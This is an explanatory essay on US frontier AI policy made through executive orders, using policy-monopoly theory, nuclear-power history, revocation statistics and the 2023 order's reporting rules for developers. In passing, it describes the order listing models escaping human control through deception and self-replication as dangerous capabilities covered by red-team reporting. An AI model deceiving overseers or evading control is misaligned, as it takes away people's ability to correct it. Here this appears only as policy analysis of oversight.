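# US frontier AI policy by executive order, and what its reversals say about a policy monopoly

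## What a policy monopoly is and how it differs from other arrangements

Between 2023 and 2026 the United States governed its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems mainly through presidential orders and voluntary agreements with the companies that build them. Congress passed some narrow provisions on AI, but as of June 2025 it had enacted no law setting up broad regulatory authority over the technology, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The presidential orders changed direction during this period. President Biden signed the main one in October 2023. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, signed an order against state AI laws that December, and in June 2026 set up voluntary federal testing of new models before release.

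Much of this policy concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training a model means gradually adjusting its billions of numbers to improve its predictions as it processes enormous quantities of text and other data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is a rough proxy for capability, but it is convenient for rule-writers because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The 2023 order set its main threshold at 10^26 operations, which would take a machine doing a billion billion operations per second a little over three years.

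In a policy monopoly, a small, settled group of specialists, officials and interests controls a field, so policy should not reverse when the White House changes hands. US frontier AI policy reversed abruptly and more than once, which makes it plausible that no durable expert group controlled it. But the political scientists who developed the idea of a policy monopoly also held that monopolies tend to end in sudden reversals. A reversal might therefore mean that no monopoly existed or that one had just broken, and telling these apart requires a fairly exact idea of what a monopoly looks like while it lasts.

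### The two conditions

The standard account comes from Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, first published in 1993. They start with the policy subsystem, the set of officials, interest groups and specialists who regularly deal with one policy field. Subsystems exist because Congress and the president can take up only a few issues at once, so specialists handle thousands of others in parallel, mostly out of public view. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) point out that a subsystem may be building up or falling apart, and that it may have one dominant interest or several competing ones. They reserve the term "policy monopoly" for a subsystem with one dominant interest.

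A policy monopoly requires a definable institutional structure that makes the policy and limits who can take part. It also requires a powerful supporting idea that ties the policy to values hardly anyone in politics will argue against, such as progress, economic growth or independence from foreign domination.

The limits on access can be formal, as when a statute gives one committee all the bills on a subject, or a matter of habit. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter on this theory, describes groups that settle their disputes among themselves even when they lose, because appealing to a wider audience would bring in newcomers and dilute their own influence. The supporting idea is meant for outsiders. Specialists work hard to persuade them that the questions are too technical for them or that the decisions have few social effects. Baumgartner and Jones give the example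 of bankers who present their lending practices as neutral rules. If the persuasion works, outsiders respond with support or indifference. Deference here means either response, since both leave the specialists alone.

Policy images and venues explain how a policy monopoly breaks down. A policy image is the way people commonly understand a policy, a mixture of fact and emotional appeal. A venue is an institution with authority to decide an issue, such as an agency, congressional committee, court or state legislature. Most issues could have several images and be decided in several venues. In Cairney's example, governments that see tobacco as an economic matter support growers and manufacturers, while those that see it as a health matter restrict smoking. In the United States, the economic image went together with oversight by the agriculture committees, but by the mid-1970s health committees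 were holding more of the hearings.

A change in either can start the process. Critics who lose inside the monopoly can go venue shopping, which means looking for a more sympathetic institution with some claim to the issue. A court or committee that takes the case gives the critics' image of the issue a respectable platform. The new image persuades other officials that the matter is their business too, their involvement brings more publicity, and the publicity draws in more institutions. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* (2000), call this positive feedback because each change makes the next one more likely. A working monopoly produces negative feedback, which absorbs disturbances much as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. The end point of positive feedback is subsystem collapse. In a 1991 passage that Hudson quotes in *Subsystem collapse*, Baumgartner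 and Jones wrote that this happens when interests "not generally supportive of the involved industry" get into the policy process in critical ways, so replacing one set of industry supporters with another does not count.

AI's image has already visibly changed once. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (R Street Institute, 2025), by an analyst who had testified at three hearings on AI, reports that the race with China had become the dominant concern in Congress by mid-2025. An image of national competition is close to the kind on which monopolies rest, since few politicians will argue against beating a foreign rival. But it meets only one of the two conditions for a monopoly. The other is an institution that can keep others out, and without one anybody can use the same popular image.

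### Civilian nuclear power, 1946 to 1979

Baumgartner and Jones developed nuclear power more fully than any of their other cases, and its institutional structure is unusually easy to see. The Atomic Energy Act, which became law on 1 August 1946, created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with members from both houses of Congress. The National Archives' *Records of Joint Committees of the U.S. Congress* explains that joint committees usually have narrow remits and normally cannot send bills to the floor, but this one could. Congress gave it exclusive jurisdiction over "all bills, resolutions, and other matters" in its field. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* cites a description of it as one of the most powerful committees in congressional history. A rewritten act of 30 August 1954 let private companies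 own and run reactors under licence from the commission, which was also supposed to promote the technology.

Nuclear power's image was as strong as its institutional structure. Baumgartner and Jones wrote in *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their book, that Americans in 1955 believed the peaceful atom would make electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power also seemed likely to bring jobs, cleaner air and less dependence on imported oil. Public enthusiasm led the government to commit itself. Attention then faded, leaving companies, the commission and a few members of Congress to work out the details.

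This arrangement survived three changes of party in the White House, in 1953, 1961 and 1969. In 1949 Bourke Hickenlooper, the Republican who had chaired the joint committee in 1947 and 1948, led a campaign accusing the commission's chairman of gross mismanagement. But the quarrel was about who ran the programme and how well, and neither party proposed taking the subject away from the commission and the committee.

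The monopoly began to face challenges in the late 1960s, partly from within, as some nuclear scientists joined environmentalists and local activists in raising doubts about safety. They could do so at public hearings on reactor licences, and could also use the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. Courts applied the act to licensing decisions that the commission had already made, while state and local governments used planning rules to delay construction. More congressional committees took an interest, most of it unfriendly, and during the 1970s critical press articles came to outnumber favourable ones. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its licensing work to a new regulator. Early in 1977 it moved most of the joint committee's civilian jurisdiction to other committees, which now shared what the joint committee had held exclusively, and on 5 August it abolished the joint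 committee. The US Code's subchapter *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* provides that, from 20 September 1977, any remaining reference to the joint committee means the House and Senate committees with jurisdiction over the subject. Cairney wrote in 2011 that the monopoly had lasted over 20 years and that the country had commissioned no new nuclear plant since 1977.

The monopoly had already broken by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, which many people remember as the turning point. Both the commission and the joint committee were gone by then. The accident fixed the new image in the public mind.

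The timing of events suggests that a change of party in the White House did not cause the nuclear reversal, even though the joint committee was abolished seven months after Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, succeeded a Republican president. Nuclear power's image had been worsening for most of a decade under presidents of both parties, and the commission was abolished under a Republican. Nuclear policy was stable for a long period, then other venues gradually took up the issue over several years, and only then did the reversal come. An order that one president signs and the next revokes after fifteen months does not fit that pattern, unless a settled arrangement was in place before the order.

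### Other ways a field can be run

Few policy monopolies have been as complete as the one over nuclear power in the 1950s. Baumgartner and Jones call many subsystems incomplete monopolies. They contrast federal river projects in the late 1940s, where the Army Corps of Engineers, congressional committees and local interests worked together, with civil aviation a decade later, where participants shared an outlook but the arrangement was much looser. They also make a point directly relevant to AI, that monopolies often fail to form at all, especially on large-scale problems where the parties and major social groups disagree about solutions.

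Four alternatives to a policy monopoly matter here, and each implies a different result when the presidency changes party. The expectations in the last column are partly the theorists' own and partly inferences from how they describe each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who is kept out | What a change of party should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy monopoly | A small circle with one accepted image of the policy | Anyone the circle can treat as unqualified | Little change in policy |
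| Issue network | Nobody clearly; policy emerges from argument among well-informed people | Citizens who do not follow the issue closely | New appointees from the same network, and movement that is hard to predict |
| Competing coalitions | The expert camp with allies in office | The rival camp, for the time being | A switch to the rival camp's long-held programme |
| Forming subsystem | Whoever has claimed the issue so far | Few people, since no settled rules exist | Large swings, with offices and jurisdictions redrawn |
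| Presidential policymaking | The president, close advisers and party | Specialists without access to the president | Reversal, and possibly more reversals within one term |

Policy under a monopoly is expected to stay stable because senior politicians depend on officials for advice, and officials depend on specialist organisations, whichever party governs. Cairney concludes that in most fields a new president should not bring a radical shift. He allows exceptions, because ideology can drive policy once an issue has reached the top of government.

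Hugh Heclo introduced the idea of the issue network in *Issue Networks and the Executive Establishment* (1978). He thought political scientists relied too heavily on the "iron triangle", a closed alliance of an agency, a congressional committee and an interest group. In energy, health and welfare policy in the 1970s, he saw large, shifting groups of people who knew the issues and each other, with no one in control. President Carter's energy plan began among experts close to conservation groups. Economists then complained that the planners had bypassed them, and tax reformers, nuclear specialists and civil rights groups joined in. Shared knowledge and a common vocabulary held these people together, though they could go on disagreeing indefinitely. Heclo thought a president who replaces an appointee probably just swaps one member of the network for another. That expectation depends on presidents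 continuing to recruit from the network, and it fails if a president is willing to do without the network's approval.

Heclo also said it would be foolish to think that networks had replaced the older closed arrangements, and Cairney notes that a closed community can exist inside an open network. A small group could therefore make the important decisions about AI even while hundreds of people take part in the public debate. Finding out whether this is happening requires looking at who writes the rules rather than counting participants.

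Competing coalitions are two or more organised camps of experts that contest the same field over many years. The field is mature and its specialists are influential, but policy can still change sharply when an election brings one camp's allies to power. That camp should already have a programme and people ready to carry it out. In a forming subsystem, specialists and institutions exist but have no settled roles or jurisdiction. Alliances are loose, and many participants have not worked out what they want. There is little to resist outside pressure, so policy can swing widely and in no predictable direction.

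No concept in this literature exactly matches presidential policymaking. The closest is macropolitics, the high-profile politics of Congress and the presidency, which Baumgartner and colleagues contrast with the quiet work of subsystems. They use crime as an example. Federal involvement was modest until the late 1960s, when public worry, press coverage and congressional hearings all increased together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The issue then returned to its specialists. Baumgartner and colleagues describe macropolitics as temporary. A field in which presidents decided everything for years, and no specialist community took the issue back, would be more unusual, and it might also be a subsystem that was still forming.

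Three of the alternatives can thus produce a reversal when the White House changes party, so a reversal alone does little to distinguish them. If coalitions are competing, there should be records of their rival proposals from before the election. If a subsystem is forming, agencies should be gaining and losing tasks. A reversal in the middle of a term, with the same party in office and the same experts on each side, would make presidential policymaking the more likely description, although new information about the technology could also cause one.

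### Whether AI has a subsystem at all

A monopoly is a kind of subsystem, which raises the question of whether AI has a subsystem at all. The most direct attempt to measure this is a 2023 study of Germany. The researchers reasoned that people in different venues talk past one another when a field is young, and come to discuss the same problems and remedies as it matures. They compared debates in parliament, two national newspapers and a government consultation from November 2017 to November 2019, a period centred on Germany's 2018 national AI strategy. They used 356 parliamentary interventions, a random sample of 281 newspaper articles out of 2,865, and 818 comments from the consultation.

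They coded 1,035 statements from these. For each statement, they recorded the speaker, which of 21 policy issues the speaker connected with AI (such as health or labour), and which of five kinds of instrument the speaker mentioned (such as regulation, investment or leaving the matter to private bodies). They then drew a network for each venue, with issues and instruments as the nodes. A link grew heavier each time someone mentioned an issue and an instrument together. An issue or instrument with many heavy links counted as central to the debate.

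The problems were fairly similar across the three venues, with technology, domestic commerce and education ranking high in each. The remedies differed, with newspapers giving most prominence to regulation and action by private bodies, members of parliament to investment and to information and education, and the consultation to regulation and to information and education. Parliament and the press became somewhat more alike between the first year and the second, largely because regulation became more prominent in both. The researchers placed German AI policy closer to the young end of the scale than the mature end, with tentative signs of convergence.

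This evidence has limits for understanding US frontier policy. The data stop three years before the release of ChatGPT, which made AI a mass concern. Newspapers make no binding decisions, so they are a venue only in a loose sense, and the researchers could not calculate how often two coders would have agreed. Convergence also means only that people discuss the same things, even if they oppose each other. A high score would therefore fit a monopoly and two entrenched coalitions equally well, though the method can detect a field that has not formed.

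*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examines opinion pieces on AI in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onward. Its preliminary finding is that academics steer the debate while party politicians stay relatively quiet. We would expect politicians to be quiet under a policy monopoly, but also when an issue is new and no party has a position yet. Writing opinion pieces is also very different from having authority over policy.

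The closest American evidence comes from the states. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined four sets of debates over AI laws enacted between 2019 and 2022. They concluded that AI in that period had no subsystem of its own, with no settled coalitions and no obvious institutional home. Advocates could therefore attach AI to whichever existing field offered the easiest politics, which they call subsystem shopping.

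A 2019 Idaho bill shows how that worked. It dealt with software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Its sponsors first presented it as a measure against racial bias, and opponents denied that there was a problem. The sponsors then dropped the requirement that the software be free from bias but kept the requirement that the public be able to inspect it. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, testified about a lawsuit over the state's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. This testimony helped shift the debate from criminal justice to government use of technology. The bill passed unanimously. One of its main backers was the bail insurance industry, whose business the software threatened. An established interest from a neighbouring field had shaped the rule, and AI developers had played little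 part.

Two debates in Colorado suggest that legislators may defer to experts on AI. In 2021 the legislature debated AI in insurance pricing, with ten insurance associations on one side and a dozen consumer, civil rights and economic justice groups on the other. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, only two witnesses opposed it outright, and some Republicans voted for it. The bills differed in too many other ways to attribute the change in voting entirely to the academics. But the survey also suggests deference to experts, since legislators of both parties ranked academics second among seven groups worth hearing on the ethics of AI.

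That is willingness to listen, which falls well short of leaving the decision to specialists. The parties also differed, with 67% of the Democrats surveyed wanting formal government regulation of AI, against 38% of the Republicans. Jacobson and colleagues saw agreement between the parties shrink as lobbying became better organised and as AI became tied to issues, such as racial justice, on which the parties already had fixed positions. Baumgartner and Jones would expect no monopoly to form under these conditions. The evidence is thin, because only 129 of the 7,355 legislators contacted (about 2%) took part, and all four case studies concern laws that passed. It also mostly concerns state policy on hiring, policing and insurance, so it doesn't rule out that a small group controlled federal policy on frontier models.

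### What would count as stable

The claim under test turns on whether an expert group was durable, so "stable" needs a meaning that someone could check against the record.

A fair test of a policy monopoly in a young field is whether its main rules outlast a change of party in the White House, as the nuclear arrangement's did three times. This test is fairer than counting years of continuity. Scholars commonly treat a subsystem as mature after about a decade, and Baumgartner and Jones write of monopolies that keep policy steady for decades. Frontier AI policy could not have met either standard by 2026, because its first major order dated from 2023. Age is also a poor guide on its own, since some fields settle quickly and others stay unformed for a long time. Rules and offices need separate tracking, because an office can keep its staff and budget while losing the task it was set up to do,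 and companies can continue a practice after the rule requiring it is gone.

Exclusive jurisdiction is easier to observe. It exists when one body can decide a matter without another body deciding it differently. One body plainly had it over nuclear power in 1950, and the growing number of congressional committees holding hearings on the subject was an early sign that this was changing. A comparable figure for AI is the 1,346 bills that legislators in 48 states introduced in 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, which describes AI as no longer a specialist concern. Introducing a bill takes little effort, though, and many of these bills have nothing to do with frontier models. It would be better to count binding decisions about frontier models and the separate institutions making them.

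Deference is the hardest of these to see, because outsiders who defer behave the same way as outsiders who have not noticed the issue. It becomes visible when outsiders have a reason to object. Under a working monopoly, others dismiss people who propose radical changes as uninformed, irresponsible or dangerous, and the proposals fail. If elected officials overrule the specialists and face no consequences, the specialists did not have a monopoly at that moment, however often those officials had asked for their advice.

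## What an executive order can do and how long orders last

Whether a rule survives a change of party in the White House is a fair test of a policy monopoly, but the result is hard to interpret without knowing how often new presidents revoke the executive orders they inherit. If new presidents revoked most of them, the revocation of an AI order would be weak evidence about who controlled AI policy. A revocation on a president's first day needs more explanation if presidents usually leave inherited orders in place.

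### Legal force and its limits

An executive order is a formal written instruction from the president to officials in the executive branch. Richards (2021) notes in the Congressional Research Service report *Executive Orders* that neither the Constitution nor any statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders, though hardly anyone disputes that they have it. An order has the force of law only if it uses a power that the Constitution or a statute gives the president. Orders on domestic matters nearly always need a statute, because orders based on the president's own constitutional powers mostly concern the military and foreign affairs.

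Executive orders bind federal officials and affect everyone else through what those officials do. For example, a president can tell purchasing officers to buy only from companies that pay a certain minimum wage, and many companies will comply because the government buys so much. To impose duties directly on a company that sells nothing to the government, the president needs a statute that allows it. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to give priority to contracts related to national defence. President Trump used it in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic, and President Biden relied on it for the reporting requirement in the 2023 AI order.

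The leading court case dates from 1952, when President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck the order down because no statute or constitutional provision authorised it. Courts now rely mainly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes.

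Presidents cannot use executive orders to give themselves spending power. In 2018 a federal appeals court struck down an order withholding grants from "sanctuary" cities and counties, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. The court reasoned that the Constitution gives the president no spending power and that Congress had not given him the power to add conditions to these grants.

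A president also cannot displace state law simply by ordering it. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to give effect to a ruling by the International Court of Justice. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the memorandum was not enforceable because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given the president that power. The same limit applies to the December 2025 order against state AI laws.

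A statute is harder to make and undo than an executive order. It has to pass both houses of Congress, and only a later statute or a court ruling can change it. Agency rules fall in between. An agency generally has to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before making it final, and the law firm advisory *Deregulatory Executive Orders* (Arnold & Porter, 2025) explains that revoking a rule generally requires the same process. A president can revoke an executive order at once by signing another, without consulting Congress or the courts. But orders do not expire when the president who signed them leaves office.

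An order's results can therefore outlive it, because a rule that an agency completes in response to the order stays in force until the agency repeals it. This protection became less certain in April 2025, when President Trump told agencies to repeal some rules without taking public comment. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *First 100 Days* (2025) reports that such directions rely on a "good cause" exception in the law, which agencies had not traditionally used in this way. If courts accept the practice, rules will be easier to reverse, though an agency would still have to repeal them.

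### How often presidents revoke orders

The political scientist Sharece Thrower published the first thorough statistical study of how long orders last, *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017). It used survival analysis on orders from 1937 to 2013, following each order year by year to estimate what raises or lowers the risk that a president will revoke it. Some possible influences were fixed at signing, such as whether one party controlled both Congress and the White House. Others changed over time, such as the political distance between the signer and the current president. The results supported Thrower's theory that both kinds matter.

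In *Executive Action that Lasts* (2024), Kenneth Lowande and Michael Poznansky corrected these data and extended them to 2021. They counted about 6,500 orders. Presidents had revoked about 1,600 of them and never revoked the other 75% or so. The number of orders formally in force had risen continuously since the start of the data, apart from one mass revocation in 1986.

Many of these orders survive because nobody has a reason to revoke them. Rudalevige points out in Good Authority's *Good to know executive orders and their cousins* (2025) that until the 1970s, a president had to issue an order to let a federal employee work past the mandatory retirement age. An order that nobody has revoked may still have changed a good deal. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how presidents alter earlier orders, reports that half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 were later altered. Presidents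 revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders falling into more than one group.

Lowande and Poznansky also estimated how a change of party affects an order's chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term, using a statistical model that accounted for war, inflation, elections and control of Congress. The chance averaged 11%, and was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. That is a large increase relative to 11%, but more than four in five orders would still be in place after a term under the other party.

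Individual presidents have also revoked few of the thousands of orders they inherited. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's on taking office in 2017.

These estimates are less solid than they look, partly because presidents sometimes revoke orders in bulk. In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 orders with a single order, which accounts for about 23% of all revocations in Thrower's original data. The White House described the revoked orders as obsolete or inactive, so this was mostly administrative cleanup, though it also gave a president campaigning against regulation some good publicity. Without Reagan's order, the share of orders ever revoked would fall from about a quarter to about a fifth. Thrower's estimates of the political effects also became weaker when she left it out.

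Lowande and Poznansky also found that the original data attributed the revocation of 65 orders to the wrong president. Correcting the errors changed the results little, but adding or removing control variables could make the main effects positive, negative or statistically insignificant. The finding that presidents tend to revoke the orders of predecessors they disagree with was the most robust. The 4.5-point estimate is therefore best taken as a rough guide. The data behind it also end in 2021, before President Trump revoked orders going back at least to Lyndon Johnson's presidency.

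Routine orders make up much of the total, so the average probably understates the risk that a prominent, disputed order will be revoked. Still, the figures show that new presidents choose a limited number of their predecessors' orders to revoke rather than automatically revoking them all, so which ones they choose is informative.

### A policy that flips and an order that stayed

Presidents have reversed the Mexico City policy at all six changes of party in the White House since 1984. The Reagan administration announced the policy that year at a population conference in Mexico City. It required foreign organisations that wanted American family planning money to promise not to perform or promote abortion as a method of family planning, even with money from other sources. Clinton rescinded the policy in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001 and Obama rescinded it in 2009. Trump restored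 and widened it in 2017, Biden rescinded it in 2021, and Trump restored it again in January 2025. KFF, a health policy organisation, calculates in its guide *The Mexico City Policy* (2017, since updated) that the policy has been in force for 23 of the past 42 years.

Presidents have mostly done this through memoranda to agency heads, which can have the same legal force as executive orders but are not counted with them, so the policy is largely missing from the statistics above. Presidents have also used numbered orders to reverse each other on whether federal contractors must post a notice telling employees that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush required the notice in 1992, Clinton revoked the requirement in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001 and Obama revoked it again in 2009. Trump left Obama's order in place throughout his first term, so even a dispute that has followed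 party lines for years does not always produce another reversal.

Congress has also passed laws on abortion and foreign aid, and these have been much steadier. The Helms Amendment of 1973 prohibits the use of American aid to pay for abortion as a method of family planning. Think Global Health's *Expanding the Mexico City Policy Undermines Global Health* notes that this restriction has applied continuously for more than 50 years. The amendment may have been easier to accept than the Mexico City policy because it is narrower, covering only American money. But its opponents would also need a majority in both houses to remove it, whereas opponents of the policy only needed their candidate to become president.

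The Trump administration has made the policy harder to undo. In January 2026 it issued three final rules that extend the restrictions to most non-military foreign aid and add new ones on diversity programmes and gender. A future president who opposes them will have to undo the rules as well as the memorandum behind them. KFF estimates that the rules could affect as much as $39.8 billion, compared with $7.3 billion during Trump's first term. Democrats in Congress introduced a bill to overturn the policy in April 2026.

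Each side of the debate over abortion and foreign aid has wanted roughly the same thing for four decades, and each new president has known in advance which policy to adopt. These reversals therefore fit competition between coalitions, rather than a new field without specialists. A reversal of AI policy could have the same explanation.

By contrast, presidential review of regulations has lasted, although it also affects powerful interests. In 1981 President Reagan ordered agencies to adopt rules only if the benefits to society outweighed the costs, and to send their analysis to the White House budget office. Ford and Carter had issued weaker requirements in the 1970s. In 1993 Clinton replaced Reagan's order with Executive Order 12866, which somewhat relaxed the test but kept the review's main features. That order has remained in force through five changes of party in the White House.

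Presidents have repeatedly changed the details of the 1993 order. George W. Bush amended it twice, and Obama revoked both amendments within days of taking office. Biden made further changes in 2023, which Trump revoked, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*. In February 2025 Trump expanded the order's definition of an agency to include independent regulators. But he kept the order, and the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* notes that the current administration has formally endorsed it. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), the budget office's list of rules under review in July 2026, still classifies them by the order's definitions.

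This arrangement partly resembles a policy monopoly. One office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), reviews the rules, and few politicians will argue that regulations should do more harm than good. However, the order also gives every president more control over the agencies, which is reason enough to keep it. Its survival is therefore ambiguous evidence of expert influence. Whether and when an order is revoked doesn't show whether it lasted because specialists protected it or because each new president found it useful.

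### Who writes the orders

An order that is easy to revoke can still contain policy that specialists wrote. Andrew Rudalevige, who has used the budget office's archives to find out where orders come from, describes the review procedure in *Central Clearance as Presidential Management* (2020). President Franklin Roosevelt began the procedure in 1933, and it still rests on an order President Kennedy signed in 1962. The budget office receives a draft with an explanation of its purpose and sends it to other agencies for comment. Agencies object, propose changes and sometimes try to enlarge their own role, which the office tries to prevent. The Justice Department then checks that the order is lawful, and the president receives the resulting draft with a note of any remaining disagreement.

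The procedure has changed little since 1962. One of the few changes came in 2006, when George W. Bush removed a requirement that drafts be typewritten.

For his book *By Executive Order*, Rudalevige studied a random sample of 544 of the roughly 5,850 orders issued between 1937 and 2004. *The Role of Federal Agencies in Presidential Administration*, a review in Notice & Comment, summarizes the results. Departments and agencies did most of the drafting for about six orders in ten, and between 44% and 49% came almost entirely from agencies outside the president's own office. Half of the orders took 33 days or less to prepare, but the average was 76 days and the slowest took about four and a half years (1,646 days). Rudalevige also found 237 proposed orders that no president ever issued, most often because of opposition within the bureaucracy, which stopped 37% of them.

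These findings weaken the view that presidents make policy alone through executive orders. An agency can use an order to give its own policy the president's authority, especially when it wants to bind agencies it has no power over. Benn (2024), in *Unilateral Action Reconsidered*, used Rudalevige's data and found that orders developed by agencies left less freedom to the officials who carry them out than orders from White House staff did, even after controlling for the orders' importance. So agencies seem to use their part in the drafting to settle the details in advance.

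But whoever drafts an order does not necessarily control the policy. Rosenblum explains in *Pluralizing the Executive* that Rudalevige expected presidents to keep drafting in the White House when an order carries out a main priority, involves several agencies or reorganises the government, and to leave technical and routine orders to agencies. Major AI orders have the features that would favour White House drafting, so an average that includes many routine orders cannot establish who wrote the AI orders.

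Presidents can also skip the procedure without legal consequence. The *New York Times* reported that President Trump's first travel ban, in January 2017, received little or no legal review before he signed it. Rudalevige's sample ends in 2004, and in 2025 he wrote that Trump's second term had greatly strained the assumption that executive policymaking follows a regular process.

Leaving agencies out of the drafting can weaken an order's implementation. *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state* examines 103 orders from 1988 to 2004 and reports that agencies with more legal protection from presidential control responded less than more open agencies to orders drafted centrally without them. An order's durability therefore depends on whether officials carry it out as well as whether it remains in force.

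### What makes revocation more likely

Besides a change of party, the best-documented influence on whether an order is revoked is how hard its effects are to undo. Lowande and Poznansky classified an order as having lasting effects if it gave up government property or information, physically moved or altered property, or assigned property or staff to a particular purpose. Selling land, moving an office and setting aside a wildlife refuge all qualify. Orders that ask for recommendations, create ordinary task forces or pass the president's duties to a cabinet secretary do not. About 41% of orders met the definition. Presidents had revoked 21% of these, compared with 30% of the others. In the model of revocation during the next term, which accounted for political conditions, the difference was 6.6 percentage points.

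The classification is rough. A computer sorted 63% of the orders by phrases in their titles, and the researchers coded the rest by hand after agreeing on 88.5% of a trial sample of 200. The lasting group also includes exemptions from compulsory retirement, which there is little reason to revoke once the employee has left. But orders in this group tended to score higher on a separate measure of importance, so trivial orders are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

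The researchers illustrate their argument with a 2015 order in which President Obama recalled military equipment, such as grenade launchers and tracked armoured vehicles, from local police. The Defense Department had little use for much of this equipment, so it usually had it destroyed. In Michigan, the National Guard blew up old vehicles for target practice. President Trump revoked the order in 2017, but revocation could not restore what had been destroyed, and the amount of such equipment in circulation did not generally increase.

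Until the early 1950s, most executive orders directly changed what happened to government property or staff, but since the Reagan administration only about one in five has done so. Most now start a policy process or change how agencies work, and a successor can stop either fairly easily. Revoking a whole order also takes less work and less agreement among agencies than rewriting it.

Orders signed when one party held both Congress and the presidency were about three percentage points more likely to be revoked in the next term. Thrower suggests in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* that conflict with Congress makes presidents produce better orders with wider support. Rudalevige has proposed that long discussion among agencies has a similar effect, but his evidence is preliminary.

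Whether an order lasts also depends on the later president's political position. *Between Two Fires* analyses changes to orders between 1955 and 2013 and concludes that presidents alter fewer orders when they face an opposing or united Congress, or when the public disapproves of them. These constraints are stronger for revocations than for amendments, and for orders that are far from the president's own views. Interest groups can also help an order survive. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a mathematical model to show how an order might strengthen a weak group enough to reduce later opposition to the policy. None of these studies directly measures whether a settled group of specialists controlled the field.

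On these measures, the 2023 AI order was fairly vulnerable to reversal. The next president came from the other party, which had also won both houses of Congress, and much of the order consisted of instructions that agencies could stop following. But Republicans controlled the House when Biden signed it, and orders signed under divided government have tended to last longer.

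## The 2023 executive order and its reporting requirement

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave more than 50 agencies more than 100 tasks, according to the Democrat Gerald Connolly in *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), a House Oversight Committee hearing transcript. Most of the tasks were to write guidance, study a problem or change how the government itself used AI. The order's main binding duty on frontier developers was in Section 4.2, which required companies to tell the government about the most powerful models they were building. Opponents attacked this requirement almost at once.

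### What companies had to report

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) told the secretary of commerce to collect information from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and was useful in many contexts. The model also had to be good, or easily modified to be good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating the search for software flaws to attack, and escaping human control through deception. Adding safeguards against these uses did not exempt a model.

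Companies had to describe their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to say who owned and held the model's weights, the parameters produced by training, and how they protected those weights. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. The last main requirement was to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published testing guidance, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

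Section 4.2 required a company whose tests showed that a model could help someone make a weapon to report the result and describe what it had done in response. The section did not stop the company from then releasing the model, nor did it require a licence, a passing score or a delay before release.

A developer can't know before training whether a model will have dangerous abilities, so the definition alone was a poor trigger for reports about planned work. The order therefore added compute thresholds, which applied until Commerce set its own technical conditions. The reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins. Biological models tend to be far smaller than general-purpose ones, so the higher threshold would have missed them.

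The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves. It covered machines in a single data centre, connected at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of the theoretical maximum, so reaching that total would take about a month.

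The order also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models. This provision relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, not the statute used for the duties on developers and cluster owners.

### Measuring a training run

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, makes a good worked example because Meta published the figures that most of its competitors keep secret. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens of training text, a token being a word or part of a word. The standard approximation, which *UberWeb* (2026) uses to compare models, is:

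operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The model uses roughly two to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For Llama, multiplying six by 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Meta's own figure.

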